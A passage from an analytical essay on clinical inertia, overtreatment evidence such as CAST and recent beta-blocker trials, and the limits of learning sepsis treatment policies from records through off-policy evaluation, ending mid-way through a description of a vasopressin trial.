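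Clinics also differ widely. Chew, Hussain and Supian (2021), in *Is therapeutic inertia present in hyperglycaemia, hypertension and hypercholesterolaemia management*, studied 552 patients at three Malaysian clinics and found that inertia over blood pressure drugs ranged from 34% to 65%. In *Clinical inertia contributes to poor diabetes control in a primary care setting*, doctors at a general clinic were less than half as likely to step up diabetes treatment as doctors at a specialist one. An agent told to follow usual practice would therefore behave quite differently depending on which clinic supplied its records.

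### Why doctors leave treatment unchanged

Doubt about the blood pressure reading is one of the best-supported explanations for clinical inertia. Blood pressure varies from hour to hour, and a single high value may be a fluke. Kerr and colleagues studied 1,169 diabetic patients with raised blood pressure who saw 92 clinicians at nine American veterans' facilities, according to *The Quandary of Improving Hypertension Control*. Clinicians who were unsure of a patient's true blood pressure were less likely to change the treatment, HealthDay reported in *Uncertainty Linked to Less Blood Pressure Treatment*. *Patient Judgments About Hypertension Control* describes this uncertainty as the main reason clinicians in the study did not intensify treatment. In *Physician Perception of Blood Pressure Control and Treatment Behavior*, most doctors said they knew the guidelines, and many of the patients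 whose treatment they left unchanged had blood pressure just above the target, where measurement error matters most.

When in doubt, these clinicians kept the current treatment, and a designer might give an uncertain agent the same rule. The rule is reasonable for one visit, but it fails if nobody takes another reading and the clinician leaves the treatment unchanged at the next visit because of the same doubt.

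But better readings don't always lead to action. Fukuda and colleagues describe a study in which a monitoring system alerted doctors when a patient's average home blood pressure had been high for two weeks. More than half of the doctors said they didn't step up treatment because they considered the level acceptable. They seem to have disagreed with the target, or at least with how strictly to apply it.

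Competing demands are a popular explanation with weaker support. On this account, doctors neglect blood pressure when a short visit has to cover several problems. *Multiple uncontrolled conditions and blood pressure medication intensification* tested this at two veterans' clinics and found the opposite. Doctors stepped up blood pressure treatment for 35% of all patients with uncontrolled pressure, but for 53% of those whose diabetes and cholesterol were also uncontrolled, perhaps because the combination made the danger more obvious. In Cotton, Aspy and Mold (2006), doctors cited competing demands in only 10 cases (14%) when explaining why they had not responded to high readings in diabetic patients.

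Another explanation is fear of causing harm. Vatri and colleagues argue that doctors see changing a long-standing, well-tolerated prescription as risky and leaving it alone as safe, so they renew it without reviewing it. The Brazilian Society of Nephrology's *I Brazilian guideline on hypertension in dialysis* also describes doctors prone to inertia as preferring the apparent short-term safety of inaction. This resembles the bias towards inaction that Ritov and Baron found in their hypothetical cases. Fear of causing harm is a plausible explanation, but it is harder to establish from prescriptions. The long delays for patients on several drugs could reflect fear of side effects, or doctors may have had no good options left.

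Doctors' judgement doesn't explain all clinical inertia. Chew and colleagues suspected that the inertia in their three clinics had less to do with doctors than with patients not taking their drugs or clinics not having them. *Barriers to Optimal Clinician Guideline Adherence* gives the example of a patient with very high blood pressure who hadn't taken his usual drug for two days. The clinician talked to him about taking it instead of prescribing more. This seems like good medicine, but it would look like inertia in a database.

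### What an agent would learn from such records

About 70% of the patients in the Malaysian blood pressure study never got an extra drug. An agent that copied the most common outcome would leave a typical patient's drugs as they were, including for many patients whose pressure stayed high. It would also learn to be most passive with patients already on several drugs. Those taking three or more were about six times as likely to experience inertia as those taking none, the strongest predictor Wan and colleagues found. The agent could not distinguish the careful decisions from the careless ones.

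An agent that learned from outcomes might seem to avoid this. Coverage isn't the obstacle, since roughly 2,000 of the Malaysian patients did get another drug. But the Spanish study shows how outcomes can mislead as well. It recorded what share of patients were still above target after 90 days:

| Condition | Doctor changed the treatment | No change |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 43.7% | 47.1% |
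| Type 2 diabetes | 61.4% | 58.5% |
| High cholesterol | 68.2% | 61.1% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and an agent that relied on them anyway would leave diabetes and cholesterol treatment unchanged. Yet LDL cholesterol fell by about 30 mg/dL in patients without inertia, twice as much as in the others. This is probably because doctors changed treatment more often for patients whose LDL was further above target. Median LDL at the start was 105 mg/dL among patients without inertia and 89 mg/dL among the rest, although that difference could be due to chance.

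Blood pressure fell by a similar amount whether or not the doctor changed anything. Patients entered the study because of a high reading, and some of those readings were high by chance, so the next ones would have been lower anyway. Abellán Alemán and colleagues mention this effect, called regression to the mean, along with the short follow-up and possible changes in patients' habits.

When all three conditions were pooled, inertia did look harmful: 82% of patients with inertia still had something uncontrolled, against 72% of the others. But that gap may partly reflect how many conditions each patient had, because a patient with three uncontrolled conditions has more chances to be left untreated for one of them and more chances to have one still uncontrolled at the end. *Delay in treatment intensification increases the risks of cardiovascular events* links slow treatment of diabetes to later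 heart disease and strokes, but here too, patients whose treatment was delayed may have differed from the others in ways the records don't show.

### Trials of faster treatment

Randomised trials avoid this problem because chance decides who gets faster treatment. The largest effect on patients' health came from STRONG-HF, a trial at 87 hospitals in 14 countries (Mebazaa, Davison and colleagues, 2022, *Safety, tolerability and efficacy of up-titration of guideline-directed medical therapies*). The 1,078 patients had gone into hospital with acute heart failure and weren't on full doses of the recommended drugs. Half got usual care. For the other half, doctors aimed to reach full doses within two weeks of discharge and saw the patients four times over two months.

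| | Fast increase | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| On a full dose of beta blocker by day 90 | 49% | 4% |
| Died or returned to hospital with heart failure by day 180 | 15.2% | 23.3% |
| Died from any cause by day 180 | 8.5% | 10.0% |
| Any adverse event by day 90 | 41% | 29% |
| Serious adverse event by day 90 | 16% | 17% |

The usual policy was clearly worse. For about every 12 patients treated the fast way, one avoided death or another stay in hospital. Most of the benefit came from fewer readmissions, and the difference in deaths alone could be due to chance. Faster treatment caused more minor problems, or at least brought more to light, since doctors who see patients more often hear about more of them.

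The trial can't separate the effect of the drugs from that of the extra visits. It also stopped early because the difference between the groups was so large, and stopping for that reason tends to exaggerate an effect. Patients in the fast group who reached higher doses did better, but this is weaker evidence because doctors found it harder to raise the dose in patients with low blood pressure or more congestion, who may have been sicker to begin with.

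TASMINH4 (McManus, Mant and colleagues, 2018, *Efficacy of self-monitored blood pressure, with or without telemonitoring*) tested a smaller change in 1,182 patients with uncontrolled blood pressure, recruited through British general practices. One group had usual care. The other two measured their blood pressure at home for a week each month and sent the readings to the practice, one by post and the other by text message. Doctors could prescribe whatever they liked in all three groups.

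After a year, systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers) averaged 140 mm Hg with usual care, 137 with posted readings and 136 with text messages. The home-monitoring groups were taking slightly more medication, about one extra drug for every eight patients. Side effects were similar, except that dry mouth was more common in the group that posted its readings. McManus and colleagues estimate that a fall of this size would prevent about a fifth of strokes, but their trial was too small to test that, with between 9 and 12 cardiovascular events in each group.

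In an earlier trial, TASMIN-SR, patients at high risk of cardiovascular disease adjusted their own medication (McManus, Mant and colleagues, 2014, *Effect of self-monitoring and medication self-titration on systolic blood pressure*). The protocol, *Targets and self-management for the control of blood pressure*, explains that each patient had a three-step plan fixed in advance and colour-coded instructions for when to use it. After a year, their systolic pressure averaged 128 mm Hg, compared with 138 under usual care, according to MDedge's *High-risk patients benefit from BP self-monitoring*. The adjusted difference, 9 mm Hg, is about twice that in TASMINH4. The comparison is rough because the patients differed, but the result fits the idea that a plan agreed beforehand leaves less room to put off the decision. The Brazilian Society of Cardiology (2019) concludes that home monitoring combined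 with a clinical pharmacist also improves blood pressure control in the short and medium term.

### What made faster changes safe

These trials were cautious about whom they enrolled. STRONG-HF admitted only patients whose circulation was stable and whose blood level of NT-proBNP, a marker of strain on the heart, was already falling. It excluded anyone who couldn't tolerate the main drugs. TASMINH4 excluded people with dementia and people whose blood pressure dropped when they stood up, since more medication could make them fall. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether doctors are too slow to increase treatment for frail patients.

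Both trials also took measurements often enough to catch mistakes. A week after discharge, NT-proBNP had risen by more than 10% in 27% of the fast group in STRONG-HF. The American College of Cardiology's *Safety, Tolerability, and Efficacy of Rapid Optimization, Helped by NT-proBNP Testing* (2022) reports that doctors gave these patients more diuretics, which remove excess fluid, and raised their other doses more slowly. These patients had more deaths and readmissions in the first three months than those whose level had fallen, but by six months the difference had gone. They were then on 70% of the recommended doses on average, compared with 80% for the others. Doctors could make this correction because they can hold or lower a daily dose, which they could not do with an operation.

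More measurement helps only if the treatment target is right for the type of reading. In two earlier trials, doctors adjusted treatment using home readings, and blood pressure control got worse. Both trials used the same target at home as in the clinic, 140/90. Blood pressure tends to be lower at home, so patients appeared to be doing better than they were, and their doctors prescribed less. TASMINH4 set the home target 5 mm Hg lower. An AI agent with plenty of data but the wrong threshold could make the same mistake for every patient at once.

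Some treatment targets are still disputed. *Pillars of Blood Pressure Management in Patients with Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* describes large trials with conflicting results on whether to lower systolic pressure below 120, and links such low levels to kidney problems and blood pressure low enough to cause faintness. For diabetes, *Time to Treatment Intensification to Reduce Diabetes-Related Complications* notes that American and Thai guidelines recommend an HbA1c below 6.5% for adults without complications or other illnesses. Treating to that level raises the risk of low blood sugar, which can be fatal, so most people aim for 7%. If a doctor leaves treatment unchanged for a patient at 6.8%, whether that counts as inertia or sensible care depends on which target is used.

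## What studies of overtreatment show

When the usual practice is to treat, copying doctors and doing nothing lead to opposite decisions. Suppose doctors prescribe a drug to everyone with a certain test result. An agent that follows usual practice prescribes it to the next patient with that result, while an agent that does nothing when unsure leaves the patient without it. If the drug has no net benefit, the first agent overtreats the patient and the second is right. For a patient who already takes the drug, however, doing nothing usually means continuing the prescription.

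### The drugs that steadied the heartbeat

Many people who survive a heart attack have premature ventricular beats, extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and these survivors are more likely to die suddenly. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, so doctors had good reason to expect the drugs to prevent deaths. According to *Preventing Sudden Death And The Use Of Prophylactic Implanted Defibrillators*, clinicians in the 1980s were optimistic about this approach, partly because they could offer it to large numbers of patients at fairly low risk. Doctors came to prescribe the drugs widely before anyone had shown that they saved lives.

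The number of extra beats was a surrogate, a measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about. A doctor could see the number fall by using a portable heart recorder, but finding out whether patients lived longer required a large trial. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that safety data from the first half of the 1980s had already linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, particularly in people with heart disease.

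The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, began in 1987. By the end of March 1989 it had recruited 2,309 heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms from them. Every patient first tried one or more of three drugs. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 patients (75%), and only these patients entered the main comparison, in which chance decided who would take the drug and who would take a placebo. The design favoured the drugs, since everyone in the comparison had already responded to one. The investigators gave the results for encainide and flecainide in *Preliminary report (1989)*:

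| Over an average of ten months | Encainide or flecainide (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Died of an arrhythmia or survived a cardiac arrest | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Died from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 22 patients who took them. An editorial, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, describes the safety board's surprise when it reviewed the figures in April 1989. The investigators stopped this part of the trial.

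Their fuller account, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (1991)*, reported 63 deaths among patients on the two drugs and 26 among those on placebo. Arrhythmias accounted for most of the difference, but more patients on the drugs also died of shock after another heart attack. Fainting, angina, heart failure and non-fatal heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so doctors watching for milder problems would have had no warning of the extra deaths. The investigators could not explain how the drugs caused them.

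The trial continued with the third drug, moricizine. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (1992)* explains that the investigators now looked for patients at higher risk of serious arrhythmias, who might therefore benefit more. They stopped that trial too, after more deaths and cardiac arrests among patients taking the drug.

An agent rewarded for suppressing extra beats would have learned to prescribe these drugs, and more data on the beats would have made it more confident. But an agent that learned from CAST to avoid flecainide in everyone with heart disease could also make mistakes. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later extended the finding to kinds of heart disease not studied in the trial.

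### What a count of reversals can show

When a randomised trial finds that an established practice is no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care, researchers call it a medical reversal. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, searched for reversals as follows:

1. They gathered 7,036 original articles from *JAMA* and *The Lancet* (2003 to 2017) and *The New England Journal of Medicine* (2011 to 2017).
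2. They kept the 3,017 that reported randomised trials of a medical practice.
3. They removed 1,373 trials of new practices, meaning those in use only within trials.
4. They removed 1,229 trials with positive or inconclusive results.
5. They looked for systematic reviews of the remaining 415 and dropped 19 that a review contradicted, which left 396.

The reversals make up 13% of all the trials and 24% of the 1,644 trials of established practices. Neither figure is the share of medical practice that is wrong, because researchers are more likely to test a practice they already doubt, and Herrera-Perez and colleagues acknowledge that editors' choices about what to publish may have affected the list. Among trials of established practices, the rate was lower in cancer journals, where *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found 64 reversals in 495 trials, or 13%.

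The figure of 396 counts trials, so some practices appear in it more than once. Two of the 20 examples that Herrera-Perez and colleagues describe concern the same operation, coronary bypass surgery on a beating heart. They also counted a practice as established if they could document its use outside trials, so some of the practices may never have been common.

A reversal can also mean only that a trial failed to show a benefit. One trial on the list offered women yearly mammograms from about age 40. Their death rate from breast cancer was 17% lower than that of women who had usual care. The 95% confidence interval ran from 34% lower to 4% higher, so the result is still compatible with a worthwhile benefit.

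A clearer case is thigh-length compression stockings, which guidelines recommended after a stroke to prevent blood clots in the legs. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, clots were as common with the stockings as without them. Adverse events affected 5% of the patients who wore them and 1% of those who didn't. Systematic reviews confirmed 53% of the 396 reversals. The reviews were inconclusive for another 28%, and the rest had not been reviewed.

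An agent therefore can't use the list to estimate how likely a given custom is to be wrong. But guidelines had endorsed several of the listed practices, which shows that a guideline's recommendation is no substitute for a trial.

### Whether to start a beta-blocker

Beta-blockers slow the heart and lower blood pressure by blocking the effects of adrenaline. Doctors who prescribe them after a heart attack have much better evidence than doctors had for flecainide. Cosentino, Cutore and colleagues (2026), in *Beta-Blocker Therapy After Acute Myocardial Infarction*, trace the practice to early randomised trials in which the drugs reduced deaths. A pooled analysis in the late 1990s found that long-term treatment reduced deaths by 23%, and guidelines came to recommend the drugs for life. However, most of those trials took place before hospitals routinely reopened blocked arteries with stents, so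 their patients received different care from patients today.

The benefit also depends on the ejection fraction, the share of the left ventricle's blood that each heartbeat pumps out. Doctors agree that patients with a fraction below 40% should take a beta-blocker. Recent trials have studied patients at about 40% or more.

Three of the trials tested whether patients should start beta-blockers soon after a heart attack. REDUCE-AMI (2024) took place mostly in Sweden. *Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction without Reduced Ejection Fraction* (Ibanez, Latini and Rossello, 2025) reported the REBOOT trial from Spain and Italy. *Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction in Patients without Heart Failure* (Munkhaugen, Kristensen and Halvorsen, 2025) reported the BETAMI-DANBLOCK trial from Norway and Denmark.

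Two other trials tested whether patients who had taken the drug for a long time could stop. ABYSS, from France, appeared in *Beta-Blocker Interruption or Continuation after Myocardial Infarction (2024)*, and SMART-DECISION, from South Korea, in *Discontinuation of Beta-Blocker Therapy after Myocardial Infarction (2026)*.

| Trial | Question | Patients | Ejection fraction | Outcomes counted | With the drug | Without it |
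|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REDUCE-AMI | Start? | 5,020 | 50% or more | Death, heart attack | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| REBOOT | Start? | 8,438 | Above 40% | Death, heart attack, admission for heart failure | 2.25% a year | 2.17% a year |
| BETAMI-DANBLOCK | Start? | 5,574 | 40% or more | Death, heart attack, heart failure, stroke, unplanned artery procedure, dangerous arrhythmia | 14.2% | 16.3% |
| ABYSS | Stop? | 3,698 | 40% or more | Death, heart attack, stroke, admission for any cardiovascular cause | 21.1% | 23.8% |
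| SMART-DECISION | Stop? | 2,540 | 40% or more | Death, heart attack, admission for heart failure | 9.0% | 7.2% |

Follow-up lasted three to four years in all five trials, but the trials counted different outcomes, so the percentages can be compared only within a row.

BETAMI-DANBLOCK is the only one of the three trials of starting beta blockers in which the drug helped. *The prognostic impact of beta blockers in ischemic heart failure* suggests that this may be partly because the trial counted more kinds of outcomes. But the extra outcomes contributed little, since unplanned artery procedures were equally common in both groups and strokes were slightly more common with the drug. Most of the benefit came from fewer heart attacks, which 5.0% of patients had with the drug and 6.7% without it. All three trials counted heart attacks, and REBOOT recorded 143 in each group. The difference between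 the trials may come from their patients or from chance.

*Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction with Normal Ejection Fraction (2025)* combined individual records from five trials, covering 17,801 heart attack patients with an ejection fraction of 50% or more. Of those assigned a beta-blocker, 8.1% died, had another heart attack or developed heart failure, compared with 8.3% of those not assigned one. The drug might still reduce the rate of these events by as much as 13% or raise it by as much as 7%.

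A separate pooled analysis covered patients with a fraction between 40% and 49%. Jernberg (2026), in *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction*, reports that the drug reduced the combined risk of death, another heart attack and admission for heart failure in these patients. Cosentino and colleagues regard this evidence as less definitive than the evidence for patients below 40%. If it holds up, the old custom is right for these patients but unnecessary for most with a higher fraction.

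An agent that follows guidelines would treat these patients differently in America and Europe. The American guidelines of 2025 strongly recommend starting a beta-blocker whatever the ejection fraction, while the European guidelines of 2023 recommend it less strongly for patients with a fraction above 40%. Jernberg, a REDUCE-AMI investigator, points out that the American guideline writers acknowledged the trial's results but kept their recommendation. Jernberg wants guidelines to stop recommending routine long-term treatment for patients with a fraction of 50% or more and no other reason to take the drug.

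### Whether to stop one

ABYSS and SMART-DECISION were non-inferiority trials, which test whether one option is at most slightly worse than another. The researchers choose a margin beforehand, and the new option passes only if the whole confidence interval falls within it. In ABYSS, the margin was 3 percentage points more bad outcomes with stopping. The estimate was 2.8 points more, but the interval extended to 5.5, so the trial did not show that stopping was safe.

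Nearly all of the difference came from hospital admissions. According to the European Society of Cardiology (2024), 18.9% of patients who stopped were admitted to hospital for cardiovascular reasons, compared with 16.6% of those who continued. Deaths and heart attacks were almost equally common in both groups. Patients and doctors knew who had stopped, which might have influenced some decisions about admission. But blood pressure and heart rate also rose after patients stopped, so at least part of the difference may have been a real effect of stopping. Quality of life did not improve, although the investigators had hoped it would.

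In SMART-DECISION, stopping treatment was non-inferior to continuing it. The trial counted hospital admissions only if they were for heart failure, and it set its non-inferiority margin as a ratio, which allowed patients who stopped to have up to 40% more events per year than those who continued. They had an estimated 20% fewer, with a confidence interval from 43% fewer to 13% more.

Whether stopping a treatment counts as non-inferior depends heavily on the margin chosen. In ABYSS, the event rate was 16% higher after stopping, with an interval from 1% to 33% higher. With SMART-DECISION's margin, ABYSS would have shown stopping to be non-inferior, even though the same interval indicates that it was worse than continuing. A designer who tells an agent to withdraw a treatment once withdrawal is "proven safe" therefore has to specify which harms count and how much extra harm is acceptable.

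### Reducing treatment in old age

Doctors often worry that blood pressure drugs do more harm than good in very frail people. An observational study of nursing home residents aged 80 or over seemed to confirm this. Among residents with high blood pressure, those who took more than one drug and had a systolic pressure below 130 mm Hg died at twice the rate of the others. An agent that learned from such records might conclude that stopping the drugs would save lives.

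Benetos (2025) tested that idea in RETREAT-FRAIL, a trial with 1,048 residents of French nursing homes who met the same description. Their average age was 90. Half had usual care, and doctors gradually reduced treatment for the other half:

- A senior consultant first identified any drugs that a resident could not safely stop.
- The doctors withdrew the others one at a time, at visits three to six months apart, provided that systolic pressure stayed below 130.
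- They halved the dose of certain drugs for a week before stopping them.
- If the pressure reached 160, they brought back the last drug at half the dose. Only 7 of the 528 residents needed this.

Residents in this group went from an average of 2.6 blood pressure drugs to 1.5, and those in usual care went from 2.5 to 2.0. During the trial, 61.7% of this group and 60.2% of the usual-care group died. Half the residents in each group had a fall, and quality of life was similar.

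The trial doesn't support the idea that fewer drugs would mean fewer deaths. The earlier finding probably arose because serious illness lowers blood pressure, so many of the residents with low readings were already close to death. The trial also doesn't prove that reducing treatment is harmless, because its results are compatible with a death rate anywhere from 14% lower to 21% higher. The difference in treatment was also smaller than planned, because the same general practitioners often cared for residents in both groups and seem to have cut back drugs for the usual-care group as well.

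### Stopping is a change of its own

The beta-blocker trials show why existing patients can't be assumed safe to stop a drug just because new patients don't need it. REBOOT compared people who started the drug after a heart attack with people who did not, while ABYSS compared long-term users who kept taking it with those who stopped. Cosentino and colleagues mention earlier evidence of a rebound after withdrawal, when the heart suddenly loses the drug's protection, a risk that patients who never started do not face.

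Long-term patients also differ from new ones. Those who had bad side effects have probably stopped already, so the people who remain may have less to gain from stopping. This could be one reason quality of life did not improve in ABYSS. However, ABYSS also included patients with an ejection fraction between 40% and 49%, who may have lost a useful drug. The trial can't separate the effect of that loss from the effects of withdrawal itself.

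Evidence that a customary treatment is useless can therefore be strong enough to justify not starting new patients on it, but not yet strong enough to justify taking existing patients off it. An agent can use different defaults for the two groups. For an existing patient, the RETREAT-FRAIL protocol is a reasonable model for testing withdrawal, since it changed one drug at a time and specified in advance when to restart it. Such precautions limit the harm to an individual patient, but they can't show whether withdrawal helps patients on average.

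### Harm that looks like the disease

Suppose a doctor gave encainide or flecainide to 20 patients like those in CAST. At the trial's death rates, the expected number of deaths in ten months would be about 1.5, compared with 0.6 on placebo. There is a one in five chance that nobody on the drugs would die. One or two deaths among 20 heart attack survivors would hardly seem strange, especially since sudden death was what the drugs were supposed to prevent. The doctor might even conclude that those patients had needed stronger treatment, and the heart recorders would show that the drugs were reducing irregular heartbeats as intended.

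A larger sample doesn't solve the problem if everyone gets the treatment. A hospital that treated 1,000 such patients would expect about 77 deaths. It could measure the death rate fairly accurately, but it couldn't know that only about 30 would have died on placebo.

Comparing patients with those of earlier years can also mislead. Stents and newer drugs have improved survival after a heart attack, so patients on beta-blockers would have done better over the decades even if beta-blockers had stopped helping. A hospital that looked only at its own results could easily have credited beta-blockers with some of the improvement.

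Without a comparison group, withdrawing treatment can also look worse than it is. In RETREAT-FRAIL, systolic pressure rose by roughly 10 mm Hg among residents whose doctors deliberately reduced their treatment. It rose by a similar amount in usual care, and the adjusted difference between the groups was only about 4 mm Hg. Without the usual-care group, the doctors could have blamed the whole rise on the missing drugs and restarted them. Benetos attributes the shared rise to regression to the mean, since residents could join the trial only when their pressure was low. The drugs that doctors withdrew in usual care may also have contributed.

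## Whether past treatment records can justify departing from them

When norepinephrine isn't enough to treat septic shock, some clinicians add vasopressin early, some add it late and some don't add it at all. Their records therefore allow comparisons that would be impossible if every patient were treated alike. Researchers have used this variation in treatment to argue that a learned policy would save more patients than clinicians do.

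### Scoring a policy that nobody followed

Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of one policy from records that another policy produced. A common method looks for patients whom clinicians happened to treat as the new policy would have, and gives them more weight. The weight of patient $i$ is

$$w_i=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t|s_t)}$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy and $\pi_b$ is the clinicians'. If $G_i$ is the total reward recorded for that patient, the estimated value of the new policy is

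$$\hat V^{\pi}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

This method is called weighted importance sampling. Suppose clinicians give vasopressin to 10% of a certain kind of patient and the new policy would give it to all of them. Each treated patient then gets a weight of 10 and each untreated patient a weight of 0, so the estimate depends only on the 10% who were treated.

The problem grows with the number of decisions, because the ratios multiply. If a policy that never chooses at random has a 90% chance of agreeing with the clinicians each hour, only about 8% of patients will have records that match it for a whole day, and about three in a million will have records that match it for five days.

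Even when no weight is zero, a few patients can dominate the estimate. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$. If ten patients out of 1,000 have weight 50 and the rest have weight 0.5, the effective sample size is about 39.

Another approach is to build a model of how patients respond and use it to estimate what the new policy would achieve. This gives steadier estimates, but they are wrong if the model is wrong. Some estimators combine the two approaches. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, recommends reporting results from several estimators, along with the effective sample size, but warns that the estimators can agree and still share a false assumption.

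### When the reason for treatment is missing

The assumption most likely to fail is that the records include everything that influenced both the clinician's choice and the patient's outcome. Clinicians give stronger treatment to patients who look sicker, and they do not record everything they see. Epidemiologists call the resulting distortion confounding by indication.

One sign of poor circulation is slow capillary refill, when colour takes too long to return to a fingertip after someone presses it. In this invented example, the records describe 1,000 patients identically, but half of them have slow refill, which nobody recorded:

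| | Given the drug | Died with the drug | Died without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal refill (500 patients) | 100 | 15 of 100 (15%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |
| Slow refill (500 patients) | 400 | 220 of 400 (55%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| What the records show | 500 | 235 of 500 (47%) | 140 of 500 (28%) |

The drug lowers the death rate by 5 percentage points in both groups, but in the records it seems to raise the rate by 19 points. More data wouldn't correct this. The records already cover 500 patients on each side, and a hundred times as many would show the same two percentages with narrower margins of error, making an agent more confident in the wrong answer.

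Real vasopressin records have this problem. In *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, Rimawi (2025) describes higher mortality among patients who received vasopressin at higher norepinephrine doses or lactate levels. (Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen.) Rimawi interprets this as a result of how sick the patients were rather than the exact timing, but an agent could take it as evidence for starting the drug sooner.

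### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to learn sepsis treatment from records is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. It learned from intensive care records how much fluid and vasopressor to give, and on average it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians had used. Off-policy evaluation estimated that its treatment policy had a higher value than the clinicians'. In a separate set of patients, mortality was lowest among those who received the doses it recommended.

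A harmful rule can also produce that second finding, so the finding doesn't confirm that a rule is good. In the invented example, patients whose treatment matched the rule "never give the drug" had a death rate of 28%, against 47% for the others. Yet if doctors had followed the rule, 25 more of the 500 patients who received the drug would have died.

Critics focused on how anyone could know that the policy was better. Zhao says work on the AI Clinician and similar systems shows both the appeal of reinforcement learning and its central difficulty, which is that the sickest patients get different treatment for reasons the records only partly capture. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019) advises readers of such studies to ask whether the agent had access to everything that influenced clinicians' decisions, and how many patients' records actually provide evidence about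 the new policy. Three of the AI Clinician's five authors helped write those guidelines.

### A rule for starting vasopressin

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, asked a narrower question. Their study, OVISS, covered patients already receiving norepinephrine and considered one decision, whether to start vasopressin. It worked as follows:

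1. They took records of 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and divided each patient's first five days of shock into hours.
2. For each hour, they gave the agent measurements such as blood pressure, lactate, norepinephrine dose and a score for organ failure.
3. The agent learned when to start vasopressin so as to maximise a reward that combined survival with improvements in those measurements.
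4. They tested the rule on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and on 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States.

In the outside hospitals, the rule differed a great deal from practice:

| | Clinicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

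Weighted importance sampling estimated the rule's advantage at 31 reward points, with a 95% confidence interval from 15 to 52. In the smaller Californian test set, the estimate was 15 points, but the interval ran from −48 to 129, so those data didn't show which policy was better.

Reward points are hard to interpret. According to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review for intensive care doctors, the agent gained 1 point for each hour a patient survived and lost 20 if the patient died. On this part of the reward, the agent therefore earned 24 points both for a patient who recovered enough to leave intensive care after 24 hours and for one who died there after 44 hours.

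Kalimouttou and colleagues also recorded, for each hour, whether the clinician's action matched the rule's. After adjusting for the patient's recorded condition, they found that the odds of dying in hospital were lower when care matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

### Why matching the rule is not proof of benefit

An odds ratio for matching care compares patients whose clinicians made different choices, usually for a reason. Since the rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients and only 31% received it, care that departed from the rule often meant that a clinician had withheld the drug. Some may have done so because the patient was about to recover, which would make the rule look worse than it is. Others may have done so because the patient was dying and the family didn't want more treatment, which would make the rule look better than it is. The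 records don't separate these cases. Kalimouttou and colleagues also suggest that early vasopressin may coincide with closer monitoring, which could help patients by itself.

They estimated how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the result, using a measure called the E-value. For a risk ratio $R$ above 1, it is

$$E=R+\sqrt{R(R-1)}$$

Death was common in this study, so the odds ratio has to be converted to an approximate risk ratio by taking its square root. The result is 0.9, and its inverse, 1.11, gives an E-value of 1.46. A factor that made both matching care and survival 46% more likely could therefore explain the whole association. The E-value for the weaker end of the confidence interval is 1.27, so a factor of that strength could make the result statistically insignificant. In the invented example, slow refill made treatment four times as likely and death about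 three times as likely.

The association also weakened when the researchers changed the analysis. When they gave distant rewards less weight, the odds ratio was 0.91 and the confidence interval included 1. The association was not statistically significant when they used two-hour steps or weighted the parts of the reward equally. When they added information about the hospital and ward in the largest outside dataset, the odds ratio was 0.87 and the interval extended just past 1.

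Some checks supported the rule. The result was in the same direction in all three outside datasets, and two comparisons designed to show no effect showed none. Simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when lactate passes 4 mmol/L, were associated with worse survival than the clinicians' choices, so the analysis did not make every rule look good.

But a different rule has passed a similar test. De Nadal (2026), in *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, studied 155 patients at one centre whose protocol called for vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg/kg/min and not before. In-hospital mortality was 31% when care followed the protocol and 53% when it didn't. After adjustment, departing from the protocol was still associated with about twice the odds of death.

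The two groups differed from the start. De Nadal's figures imply that 63 of the 98 patients whose care followed the protocol never needed enough norepinephrine to qualify for vasopressin. Of the 57 whose care departed from it, 38 reached that dose and didn't get the drug. Adjusting for recorded severity removes some of this difference, but de Nadal warns that confounding by indication may remain. In half of the patients it selected for vasopressin, the OVISS rule would have started the drug at a norepinephrine dose of 0.20 or less, which is earlier than this protocol allows, so we can't read both studies as proof that following their rule saves lives.

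### What the randomised trials tested

Randomised trials avoid confounding by indication, and two recent ones bear on these learned policies, though neither tested one.

PRECIS-2's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Trial* describes a comparison of two thresholds for adding vasopressin. Thirteen American hospitals alternated each month between recommending it when a patient's norepinephrine-equivalent dose reached 0.1 µg/kg/min and when it reached 0.4. Clinicians could override the recommendation. The main outcome was death within 28 days.

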